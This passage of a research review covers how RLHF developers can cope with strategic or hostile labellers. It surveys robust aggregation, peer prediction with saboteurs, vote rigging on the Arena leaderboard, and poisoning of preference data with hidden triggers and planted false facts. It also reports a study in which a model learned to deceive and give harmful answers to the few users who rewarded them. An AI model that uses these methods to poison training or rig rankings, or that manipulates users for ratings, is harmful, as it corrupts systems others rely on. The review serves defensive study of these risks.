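A few researchers have studied both kinds of participant in one model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues examine how a standard tool of secure machine learning behaves when its users are self-interested. Each voter wants the combined list of numbers to be close to her own preferred list. If the developer averages the lists, one voter can get exactly the result she wants by exaggerating enough.

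The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each voter in effect pulls the result toward her report with equal force, however far away it is. Colluding voters who make up less than half of the total therefore can't move the result arbitrarily far, which is the kind of protection needed under the adversarial account.

The geometric median does not make honesty a voter's best choice. She can't pull the result harder by exaggerating, but she can choose the direction of her pull. If the other reports lie along a line, the result moves easily along the line and hardly at all across it, so she may get closer to her target by pulling mostly along the line, even if the target lies to one side. In an example with three voters, honesty leaves the voter almost 1.15 times as far from her target as the best lie would. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that with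 more voters, this ratio has no upper limit.

They also prove a more encouraging result for large crowds whose reports are drawn at random from one population. The ratio has a limit, which depends on how unevenly the crowd resists movement in different directions. If it resists equally in all directions, lying gains nothing. If it resists four times as strongly in one direction as in another, the limit is at least 1.25, and at a hundred times it is at least 5. Lying therefore gains most on the most polarised issues. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which voters shift their reports toward the polarised issue, which makes the reports more lopsided and increases the gain from lying.

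Rescaling the features before taking the geometric median can reduce the influence of polarised issues. For a voter with known priorities, the right rescaling would remove any gain from lying when there are many voters, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to find it.

They conclude that a median taken feature by feature protects better against lying, but it can produce a result nobody could want. If three people would each spend the whole budget on a different project, the median for every project is zero, and the money goes unspent. The geometric median gives each project a third of the budget. A developer faces the same problem when more of one kind of output means less of another, so the box assumption that makes the feature-by-feature median strategyproof also hides this problem.

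Eliaz asks for more than either account does alone. In his model, up to k of n players are faulty, and nobody knows who they are or what they will do. They may be confused or malicious. They may also want something that the rules do not offer, like voters who stay at home to punish a candidate whom they still prefer to his opponent. Eliaz requires two things:

- Following the rules is each remaining player's best choice, whatever the faulty players do, as long as the other non-faulty players follow them too.
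- The outcome is the one the designer wanted, even after the faulty players have done their worst.

With k = 0, the first requirement is that honesty be an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With k = n − 1, it is the usual requirement that honesty be best whatever anyone else does. A second-price auction meets the first requirement for every k but fails the second at k = 1.

The main theorem covers a wide class of goals when there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. With ten players, that allows up to three faulty ones. Each player announces what everyone's preferences are and which outcome should follow. If seven or more agree, they get that outcome, so three faulty players can't block it. If exactly six agree, the other four can overturn the result only by all proposing the same alternative, which must be one that none of them would prefer if the preferences the six announced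 were correct. At least one of the four is not faulty, and she will join the challenge only if the six have misdescribed her preferences. In all other cases, whoever names the largest whole number picks the outcome. Such proofs often use this rule to make disagreement unstable.

Labelers could not play this game, because each would need to know what all the others want. The model also represents preferences only as rankings, so the designer can't aim for the highest social welfare, which depends on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. A large crowd may provide some of this stability without special rules. *Fault tolerance in large games* proves that games with many players have some resistance to irrational players and to coalitions, whereas a Nash equilibrium in general offers no protection from either.

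### Paying a crowd that contains saboteurs

*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) considers a payment scheme that faces both threats. Most workers care only about pay, but a share α ignore the payments and collude to cause trouble.

Because peer prediction bases a worker's pay on her peers' answers, saboteurs can choose answers that make honest work pay less and dishonest work pay more. In the simple version of the scheme, careful workers who agree on 75% of two-way questions earn 0.25 per unit of pay. The guarantee allows an error of about 4α, plus an error that shrinks as workers answer more questions. At α = 10%, the 4α term alone is 0.4, more than the entire payment, so the guarantee is worthless. At α = 1%, the term is 0.04.

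A better version borrows a method from robust statistics. To calculate a worker's payment, the developer sorts that worker's answers into batches of K questions, one batch for each peer. A saboteur can falsify all of his own batch but none of the others. The honest batches differ from one another only by chance. A false batch must differ a lot from them to do much harm, and then it stands out. The remaining error is proportional to α/√K, so it shrinks toward zero as the batches grow.

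This contrasts with the robust methods for RLHF, whose error never vanishes while the corrupted share stays fixed. The improvement comes from knowing who gave each answer. Mandal and colleagues' attacker can spread his changes over the whole dataset, while a saboteur with one account can corrupt only the answers from that account. Developers who keep records of who gave each label, as the strategic methods require, may therefore also defend better against hostile labelers. The records do not help if an intruder can edit everyone's answers.

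The scheme tolerates very few saboteurs. The proof relies on a learning method that works only if α is below 1/900, which allows two saboteurs in a crowd of 2,000. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that any better learning method could replace it and raise the limit. They also assume that all honest workers' answers are related in the same way, which is less plausible for matters of taste than for questions such as whether a picture contains a bus. For questions that have a right answer, a second version of the scheme both rewards honest work and recovers the right answers, but its limit on α is 1/2,700 or lower.

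The table compares the three approaches for a crowd of 1,000.

| | Hostile participants tolerated | What the others can rely on | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and colleagues | 499 | A result that the hostile group can't move without limit | People report their preferred parameters directly |
| Eliaz | 498 | Honesty is best and the outcome is right | People know one another's preferences |
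| Schoenebeck and colleagues | 1 | Honest work pays best, up to a small error | Honest workers answer in similar ways |

None of these models covers the whole path from noisy comparisons to a trained policy, so none gives an RLHF developer both guarantees. An and Du's 2026 review lists incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

A natural way to combine the two methods would be to fit each labeler's parameter by trimmed likelihood and then take the median. An attacker who can alter 1% of all labels can corrupt 10% or more of the labels in at most one labeler's file out of ten, and a median can withstand that many bad estimates if the honest majority is clear. But trimming would still have to handle corruption of up to 10% in each remaining file. Each labeler's own comparisons would have to meet the coverage requirement for that share, so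 the limit of eight features would apply again. Mild preferences would also remain easy to reverse. Neither Kleine Buening and colleagues' proofs nor those of Mandal and colleagues cover this method.

### Using what an attacker is likely to want

A developer who knows something about the attacker's goals can also use a model of the attacker that falls between the two accounts. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) treats an adversary as a self-interested opponent who gains from every possible error. Most real opponents gain from only some errors. An online seller wants a product to look better than it is, never worse. The developer can therefore list the goals an opponent might have and defend against those alone. Listing every possible goal is the same as defending against an adversary, and listing none is ordinary training.

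Their work concerns altered images rather than false labels, but it shows the harm that unnecessary caution can do. They trained a ten-category image classifier to withstand any small alteration that would cause a mistake. The table lists its accuracy against several opponents.

| Opponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gains from any mistake | 45.5% |
| Gains from three wrong answers per category | 58.5% |
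| Gains from one wrong answer per category | 69.9% |
| None | 79.8% |

An ordinary classifier scored 93.1% on unaltered images, 13.3 percentage points higher than the defended one. Training against a shorter list of goals generally narrowed this gap and worked much better against opponents who had those goals.

The same idea could make robust training on preference labels less cautious. Suppose output A wins 50.5% of its comparisons with B, and up to 3% of the labels may be false. If every label were honest, A's share could be anywhere from 47.5% to 53.5%, so the developer can't tell which output is better. Now suppose only B's supporters have a reason to tamper. They would have changed labels from A to B, so A's honest share is between 50.5% and 53.5%, and A is better.

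The developer may be wrong about the attacker. If A's supporters were the ones who tampered, the honest share could be as low as 47.5%, and the developer would confidently choose A when B was better. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that such mistakes did harm in their image tests, but that the harm was often manageable. Listing more possible goals makes a mistake less likely but brings back some of the caution the developer wanted to avoid.

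## When a dissenting label is a preference and when it is an error

The two accounts differ most in what they count as a false label. Mandal and colleagues assume that all honest labelers share one true reward, so someone who consistently departs from it is supplying corrupted data. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each labeler has her own reward and a label is false only if it misstates what she wants, so someone who disagrees with everyone else may still be honest.

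### Ten labelers who prefer blunt answers

Suppose 100 labelers each compare 100 pairs of answers that differ by one unit of bluntness. Ninety of them slightly prefer tactful answers, with a weight of −0.3 on bluntness, and the other ten strongly prefer blunt ones, with a weight of 4. The ninety choose the blunter answer 43% of the time and the ten choose it 98% of the time, so 4,812 of the 10,000 labels favour the blunter answer. These figures ignore estimation error.

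| Method | Weight on bluntness | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit all the labels together | −0.08 | Tactful |
| Trim at ε = 0.1, then fit | −0.31 | Tactful |
| Take the median of the labelers' weights | −0.30 | Tactful |
| Average the labelers' weights | 0.13 | Blunt |
| Leave the ten out | −0.30 | Tactful |

Trimming drops the 1,000 labels that fit worst, all of which favour the blunter answer. The ten supplied 982 such labels, so the result is almost the same as if the developer had never hired them. The median gives each of the ten a vote, but the 90 on the other side outvote them, however strongly the ten feel.

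A minority of this size can change the result under either method. If the other 90 labelers had mild preferences and split 48 to 42 in favour of tact, the ten would tip the result toward bluntness under both.

The average is the only method in the table that gives the ten what they want, because it reflects how much they care. If bluntness can range from −1 to 1, a blunt model leaves labelers 0.13 better off on average than a neutral one, and a tactful model leaves them 0.13 worse off. But the ten may be exaggerating. If their true weight were 1 but they answered as though it were 4, their labels would look the same, and the tactful model would be better for the group.

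### Why the labels cannot settle the matter

Now suppose that all 100 labelers have a weight of −0.3, and an attacker has taken over ten of their accounts and answers as someone with a weight of 4 would. The developer sees the same pattern of labels as before, but a tactful model is now better than a blunt one by 0.6 per labeler.

A method that uses only the labels has to treat both cases alike. Picking the tactful model loses 0.26 per labeler if the minority is honest, while picking the blunt model loses 0.6 if the accounts are stolen. The best hedge is a bluntness of about −0.4, which loses about 0.18 in either case. Collecting more labels from the same accounts would not reduce this loss.

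Statisticians face the same problem when they look for groups in contaminated data. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) considers data from several distinct groups, to which an attacker can add any points. If the attacker can add as many points as the smallest group has, the added points can pass for another group. The proposed algorithm therefore returns more candidate averages than there are real groups. Each real group's average is close to one of the candidates, but the developer needs other information to decide which candidates match real groups.

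### What other information can show

Without labelers' identities, the developer can't tell that there are two camps, because the 4,812 choices of the blunter answer could also have come from 100 labelers who all have a weight of −0.08. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of methods, including most practical ones, can't reliably estimate from anonymous labels how much labelers' rewards vary. Pairs of labels from the same person can help reveal this variation. A labeler would choose the blunter answer in both of two comparisons 23% of the time if all 100 labelers were alike, and 26% of the time with the two camps.

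Forcing labelers to choose can also hide what they think. If they split evenly between two answers, half may prefer each one, or nobody may care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and when it comes from a forced choice. An and Du describe Chidambaram and colleagues' argument for adding a third possible response, because two-way choices alone may not let a developer separate groups with different preferences.

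Once the developer knows who gave each label, it can investigate the ten dissenters in several ways.

| Extra information | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave each label | Whether a few labelers account for the dissent | Whether they are honest |
| Identity checks | Stolen or duplicate accounts | Whether real people are exaggerating |
| Repeated questions | Random clicking | Whether a consistent labeler is lying |
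| Questions with verifiable answers | Carelessness or ignorance | Whether she lies only about bluntness |
| Her choices when she uses a model herself | Whether she really prefers blunt answers | How much weight she should have |

Repeating questions to check for consistency can mislead a developer who uses no other test. The ten would repeat their answers 96% of the time and the ninety only 51%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. The developer would therefore doubt the honest majority and trust the attacker.

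Labelers' backgrounds can help separate dissent from carelessness. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate right answer for each group of labelers. When a labeler departs from the majority, the method treats her answer as real disagreement if the rest of her group agrees with her, and as a probable error if it doesn't.

The NUTMEG paper simulated 150 labelers, split 80/20 into two groups, who answered 500 questions with five labels per question. As the groups disagreed on more questions, five methods that assume a single right answer got steadily worse at recovering the minority's view. NUTMEG, which doesn't assume a single right answer, recovered most of it. Its estimates of labelers' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for the most similar single-answer method. But the unreliable labelers in the simulation answered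 at random, whereas an attacker's accounts could all claim the same background and look like a small group with a sincere view.

### Labelers who have no settled preference

Some labels reflect neither a firm preference nor an attempt to deceive. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such labels in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot answers. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people from Prolific rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

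PRISM contains 44 cases in which someone rated an identical answer more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. *PluriHarms* compared ratings that the same person gave to differently worded versions of the same request. In 17% of 281 such comparisons, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

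To see how inconsistent labelers affect the majority's view, they measured how widely each labeler's ratings varied within a theme, relative to random sets of her own ratings. They then split the labelers into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The reversed judgements on 18.6% of prompts, mentioned earlier, come from simulated panels of five labelers, which Ghafouri and colleagues consider a typical size for RLHF. Compared with results from all labelers, the majority changed on 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when drawn only from the less consistent half.

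The choice of labelers clearly matters, but these results don't establish that filtering makes the labels more accurate. A labeler's inconsistency score rises if she sees a real difference between two prompts about drugs and rates them 10 and 90, and falls if she rates every such prompt at 100. The filter may remove people who draw finer distinctions, or who are more permissive, along with people who have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model.

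These findings fit the adversarial account better than the strategic one, because a strategyproof method can't elicit a preference from a labeler who has none. But the developer might need a large ε. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. The errors may also lean toward permissiveness, in which case correcting for random flips would not remove them.

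Tests on known spammers also suggest caution about filtering. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters that use only the answers, on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers by other means. Spammers made up 19 of the 123 people who judged potentially harmful language in one dataset, and 40 of the 207 people who answered a survey about crowdwork in the other.

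The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of labelers. Removing more eventually moved the average answer away from the genuine labelers' average. If a developer had removed as many people as there were spammers, at least half of those removed would have been genuine. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. The genuine labelers were more varied, so filters that penalise unusual answers often removed them instead.

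### Labelers who miss a changed answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the response the participant had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants did not object in 182 of the 200 cases (91%).

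This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are false. The participants had already chosen when Wu made the swap, and the page showed only one response, so they couldn't compare the two. In 69 cases, the explanation fitted the participant's original choice, which suggests that her preference survived even though she missed the swap. In 42 cases, the participant gave reasons drawn from the response she had rejected. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either response.

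The result fits the adversarial account because it suggests that labelers who review their own records would miss most tampering. The 42 cases also count against the assumption, in both accounts, that an honest labeler has a stable preference to report.

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. In the smaller of two models, reversing the labels on the closest comparisons changed which response the model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, while reversing them on the clearest comparisons did so in 23%. This is the opposite of the earlier linear example, where false labels on close comparisons did less damage than those on clear ones. If Wu's result holds more widely, trimming can't pick out the false labels that do the most harm, which are those on close comparisons.

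### Shifts that many labelers share

Labelers' preferences may also change together while they work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that people under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material, come to favour responses that comfort and validate the user. This hypothesis is based on reports of strain among content moderators and other workers who label harmful material, and there is no direct evidence for it from preference labelers.

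In their model, the change in a response's recorded share equals the fraction of labels given under strain times the effect of strain on each label. If strain affects 20% of labels and makes a labeler 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response's overall share rises from 50% to 53%. This raises the fitted reward difference by 0.12 and, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting response by 3.3. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift in share.

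Labelers who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. They propose checking whether labelers prefer comforting responses more as they see more distressing material, and whether this effect is strongest on distressing topics. Labels that stayed stable, after controlling for topic and changes in instructions, would be evidence against such an effect.

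Neither account fits this kind of shift well. The labelers honestly report what they prefer at the time, so a strategyproof method would accept their answers. A robust method with ε = 3% would cover the changed labels as corruption, but only if the developer decides that people's true preferences are the ones they have when rested.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a labeler

Instead of removing labelers, a developer can estimate how far to trust each one. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) fit a trust value αₖ for each labeler k together with a reward that all labelers share:

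P(k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αₖ × (r(A) − r(B))))

A positive αₖ means the labeler tends to choose the better output, and a value near zero means her answers carry little information. If αₖ is negative, she tends to choose the worse output, and the developer can learn from her by reversing her answers.

If the reward and every trust value change sign, all the probabilities stay the same, so the labels can't determine which camp is right. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the camps by siding with the majority. Training starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero, so the first step follows the larger camp, and later steps reinforce that choice.

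Their simulations confirm that the method depends on a reliable majority. It found the right reward in all 200 runs when three labelers were reliable and one tended to choose the worse output, but failed in all 200 when those numbers were reversed. In a simulated robot task with one such adversary among four labelers, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as with the best competing method. But all the labelers were simulated, and the researchers had defined every systematic disagreement as error.

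This method could be worse than trimming for the ten labelers who prefer blunt answers. All the labels together lean slightly toward tact, so training would probably settle on a reward that strongly favours tactful answers, with a small positive trust value for the other ninety labelers and a large negative one for the ten. The developer would then be treating the ten labelers' choices of blunt answers as evidence for tactful ones, and the more consistently they chose blunt answers, the stronger that evidence would appear.

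The method also gives each labeler only one trust value, so it could reverse the ten labelers' answers about accuracy even though they may agree with everyone else on it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers is appropriate only when labelers share an objective, and could otherwise override valid minority preferences.

### When a developer may remove dissent

Whether a developer is justified in removing dissenters depends on why it uses labelers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. They can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority to decide how the model should behave, because they represent the public. The table applies these roles to dissent, using Coyne's examples.

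| Labelers' role | Example | Is removing dissenters justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Yes, if they depart from the developer's view |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Yes, if they lack the relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | No, because it would distort the estimate |
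| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | No, because they are there to represent the public |

The adversarial account, which assumes a single true reward, fits the first two rows. The InstructGPT paper states that the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Coyne notes that they screened out labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The strategic account fits the last row best, since it assumes that every labeler's preferences should affect the outcome.

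Whether the developer should count the same ten labelers' labels therefore depends on the question it is asking. If it is choosing a house style, it may decide on tact and ignore their labels. If it wants to know whether the public finds blunt answers rude, it should keep the labels and record the split of opinion. In any of the four cases, it may remove an account that it knows an attacker has taken over, because the attacker isn't one of the people it meant to ask.

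Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for a failure to take minority preferences into account when ethics requires it. It can happen when a developer wants labels to represent the public but removes outliers or averages them away, as it might if the labelers were only there to extend its own judgement. Coyne recommends collecting and combining labels separately for different qualities. A developer could then remove outlying labels about medication doses and keep all the dissent about politics, though it would still have to decide how much each quality should count.

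Authority also depends on how the developer recruits labelers. Coyne argues that labelers can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. A developer that hires whoever is available on a crowdwork platform can't claim that the majority's view has this authority, even if it counts every vote.

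## Evidence on how labelers, users and attackers behave

Once a developer has decided whose preferences count, it still has to judge how people are likely to corrupt the labels, and the evidence on this is uneven. There are no known cases of hired labelers lying on comparisons to steer a model. In laboratory experiments, however, people change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it, and on public websites, people cast fake votes in large numbers. Researchers staged the published poisoning attacks on preference data.

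### People who know they are training an AI

The closest laboratory tests of the strategic account use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither gets anything. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants playing for $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Some players learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. They rejected unfair splits more often than other players did, even though this cost them money, and they did so whether or not they could benefit from the AI's training.

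These players gave misleading data in the sense that matters to the strategic account. They wanted to influence what the AI learned, so their choices no longer showed which offers they would ordinarily accept. But they kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again and knew that no AI would learn from their choices. A habit of this kind would make mechanism design less effective, because mechanism design assumes that people stop misreporting once they no longer benefit from it.

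Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, ran three later experiments in which people could profit by misleading an AI. They told some players that the AI would learn from their responses and then, in a follow-up session, respond to proposals made either by the same players or by others. A calculating player who expected to make those proposals would accept unfair offers, both to keep the money now and to train the AI to accept unfair offers from her later. The players rejected unfair offers instead, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

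So people care about what a model learns and will pay to influence it, but they don't necessarily find the lie that serves them best. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a similar result from a user study with an AI decision assistant, in which people's strategic responses showed the biases that psychologists find in other decisions. It also proves that these biases can leave the firm running the algorithm better or worse off than if everyone were fully rational.

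Workers outside the laboratory sometimes steer an algorithm on purpose. The same paper cites Uber drivers who coordinated the times they logged on and off the app to influence surge pricing, which raises fares when drivers are scarce. The drivers could see how fares changed and try again. A hired labeler, by contrast, usually can't see how her labels changed the model and may never use it.

### Votes on public ranking sites

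Steering is much easier on ranking sites. On Arena, formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the AI models by the resulting scores. The votes can also be used in training, since the site has publicly released more than 100,000 of them. Developers also receive user data from the site. A study by Singh and colleagues, reported by the technology news outlet The Decoder, found that Google and OpenAI got more of this data than others. The site's operators reject the study's conclusions.

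Three groups of researchers have estimated how many rigged votes it takes to change the ranking, all of them in offline simulations:

- *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* used about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could raise a model's rank. Five hundred would be 0.03% of the total.
- *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) put the cost of promoting a favourite or demoting a rival at roughly a thousand votes, on a copy of the site without its defences.
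- Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, worked with 100,000 votes and 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 rigged votes could move many models up two or three places, and up to 10,000 could move one as many as 20 places.

The numbers are low because an attacker can use nearly every vote. When the site had about 190 models, a given model appeared in about 1% of comparisons, so casting 500 votes for it would take some 50,000 comparisons. But votes between two other models also help, because the Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by Borda count, just as ordinary RLHF ranks outputs, and lowering a close rival's score is as useful as raising the favourite's.

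To vote this way, the attacker has to work out which model wrote each answer. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with more than 80% precision and did better than chance on proprietary ones.

Fleisig and colleagues also found ways to move the ranking without any false votes. Entering ten copies of a well-chosen rival can change the Borda scores. One model rose from 19th place to 4th this way, though most gained between one and seven places. A voter can also choose prompts that suit her favourite model. Suppose model A beats model B in 480 of 1,000 comparisons overall but wins 80% of the time in Amharic. If she adds 100 comparisons in Amharic and votes honestly on all of them, A's total rises to 560 of 1,100, and A moves ahead of B. With all their methods combined, the researchers could move a model up by as many as 45 places.

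The strategic account does not cover the choice of prompts because it assumes that the developer decides what each labeler compares. The adversarial account covers it only if the developer counts honest votes as corrupted.

A change in rank can also make an attack look more harmful than it is. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. When two models are that close, users lose almost nothing by getting the second-best one. The robust guarantees limit the loss in reward, and by that measure the error is negligible. The change still matters a lot to a company that advertises its first place or to someone who has bet on it.

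People bet on which company will lead the ranking. One such wager, for the end of 2025, attracted 531 traders and $447,000 in trades, according to the listing in Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31?*. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target?* describes a similar bet that pays out on the ranking at noon on December 31, 2026. A bettor can therefore gain from rigged votes without working for any AI company. One anonymous bettor claimed to have made more than $10,000 this way, but the site's operators answered that their defences filter out such votes, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

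Castle, a bot-detection company, points out that the offline simulations can't show what an attack would cost today. The thousand-vote estimate came from researchers who also worked with the site's developers on defences such as login requirements, limits on how fast people can vote and tests to keep out bots.

Fake votes are well documented on other sites. Castle cites Reddit's July 2026 statement that its systems were revoking nearly two million fake votes a day. Reddit votes already serve as preference labels. Stanford Human Preferences, one of the datasets in Yang and colleagues' experiments, uses comments' scores to infer which comment readers preferred. In June 2026, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of a song that had briefly topped its US chart. A betting market had already paid out on the chart, but nobody has shown that a bettor was behind the streams.

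The clearest case of steering on Arena itself involved a developer, Meta, which in 2025 entered an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters. It reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* says that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. The voters may all have been honest, and no rule for combining their labels would have prevented Meta from learning what they liked and supplying it.

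### Feedback from chatbot users

Chatbot users who click thumbs up or thumbs down have a more obvious stake in the model than hired labelers do. The most detailed public record of their behaviour dates from 2022, when Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online for adults in the United States. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the conversations in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. They classed about 30% of participants as hostile because they sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. The table shows what share of a sample of the chatbot's messages hired workers considered good.

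| User's feedback on the message | Ordinary conversations | Hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Hostile users still liked the better messages and disliked the worse ones, much as other users did, although their likes distinguished good messages from bad ones less sharply. They also clicked less, and their conversations contained 29% of the chatbot's messages but only about 19% of the likes. A developer who assumed that 30% of feedback was corrupted because 30% of users were hostile would be far too cautious about sabotage.

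Honest disagreement was much more common. If the samples are typical, the workers rejected about 10% of users' likes and about half of their dislikes, or roughly 30% of all the feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), an earlier study of the same chatbot, asked workers to like or dislike the messages, and they agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The two studies therefore conflict on whether likes or dislikes are more reliable. In both, workers disagreed with at least a fifth of the feedback, but that feedback wasn't necessarily false, because users knew what they were asking for and workers had to guess when they read the conversation later.

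*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) describes public chatbots as attracting careful users, careless users and some who deliberately try to teach the chatbot bad behaviour. These last users may not use the feedback buttons to do so, and the BlenderBot data suggest that most hostile users don't.

Sincere feedback can also do damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosures in listing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, among the risks of learning from user feedback. Users who reward flattery are reporting what they like, so their labels, like those of labelers under strain, fit neither account well.

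### Careless work and borrowed answers

Carelessness is easier to document than lying, though much of the evidence comes from work other than preference labeling. The 34% of Prolific participants who admit to using language models did so for open-ended questions, where a chatbot saves a lot of typing. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so preference labelers may instead be tempted to guess without reading them.

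In the two datasets described earlier with independently identified spammers, spammers were 15% and 19% of the people. If they had been comparing outputs at random, half of their labels would have matched honest ones, so roughly 8% and 10% of all labels would have been false. With feature vectors no longer than 1, the coverage requirement of Mandal and colleagues allows at most ten features when 8% of labels are corrupted.

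Surge AI, a company that sells labeled data, checked 500 votes from Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. Random votes would produce about 50% disagreement, so if Surge's reviewers were right, the votes contained almost no information about quality. Surge attributes the disagreement to voters' taste for length, bold headings and emojis. If that explanation is correct, collecting more votes wouldn't help, because voters who skim would all make the same mistake. However, Surge has a commercial reason to find casual voters unreliable, and its reviewers may value different things than the voters do.

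Nobody seems to know how many chatbot users click carelessly when comparing responses. Cai and Li assume that such users exist and designed a filter for them.

### Poisoning experiments

Researchers have shown many times that someone who can alter preference data can change the trained model. Yang and colleagues list several such attacks, including those by Rando and Tramèr in 2023 and by Baumgärtner, Pathmanathan, Fu, Nika and their colleagues. Hillel and colleagues observe that the attacks in this research mostly changed a model's style or planted hidden triggers, phrases that switch on a bad behaviour. Attacks on preference data also typically assumed that the attacker controls both the prompts and the responses. Flipping labels requires less control, since the attacker doesn't have to insert new comparisons.

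In the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier, flipping 5% of the labels did little harm to ordinary DPO, but flipping 30% did much more. An outsider would find it hard to flip that many labels in a large dataset, but an insider or a faulty script might do so.

Hillel and colleagues studied whether a weaker attacker, an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers, could plant false facts, insecure programming habits or fake financial news in a model that other people use. To see how much damage was possible, they first inserted false examples directly into the training data. With 200 false examples among 2,000, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check would have missed the problem.

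Those figures are for an attacker with access to the data. A user who has only feedback buttons must get the model to produce the false statement before she can reward it. Hillel and colleagues report that a few hundred interactions were enough for the planted behaviour to appear in other contexts. But they trained small models (seven billion parameters each) released in 2023 and 2024 on a simulated stream of feedback. Also, no single user of a popular chatbot supplies close to 10% of its feedback.

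A smaller share might still be enough. Hillel and colleagues cite 2025 research finding that the effect of poisoning depends more on the number of malicious examples than on their proportion. If 200 examples also worked in a dataset of 100,000, they would make up 0.2% of it.

Coverage explains how this could happen without contradicting the robust guarantees. One planted fact concerned an invented animal called a wag. Honest users never ask about wags, so the attacker supplied all the data about them, though little of the data overall. Mandal and colleagues' guarantee under uniform coverage requires honest data in every direction, and no dataset has honest comparisons about every animal someone might invent. Their weaker guarantees concern the policy's average reward, which hardly falls if almost nobody asks about wags.

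*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows a related effect without any attacker. The researchers simulated a population in which 2% of users would give good ratings to harmful answers. The model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and gave them harmful answers, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. Misleading feedback was rare in the overall dataset but dominated these users' conversations.

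### Whether the corrupted share is small enough

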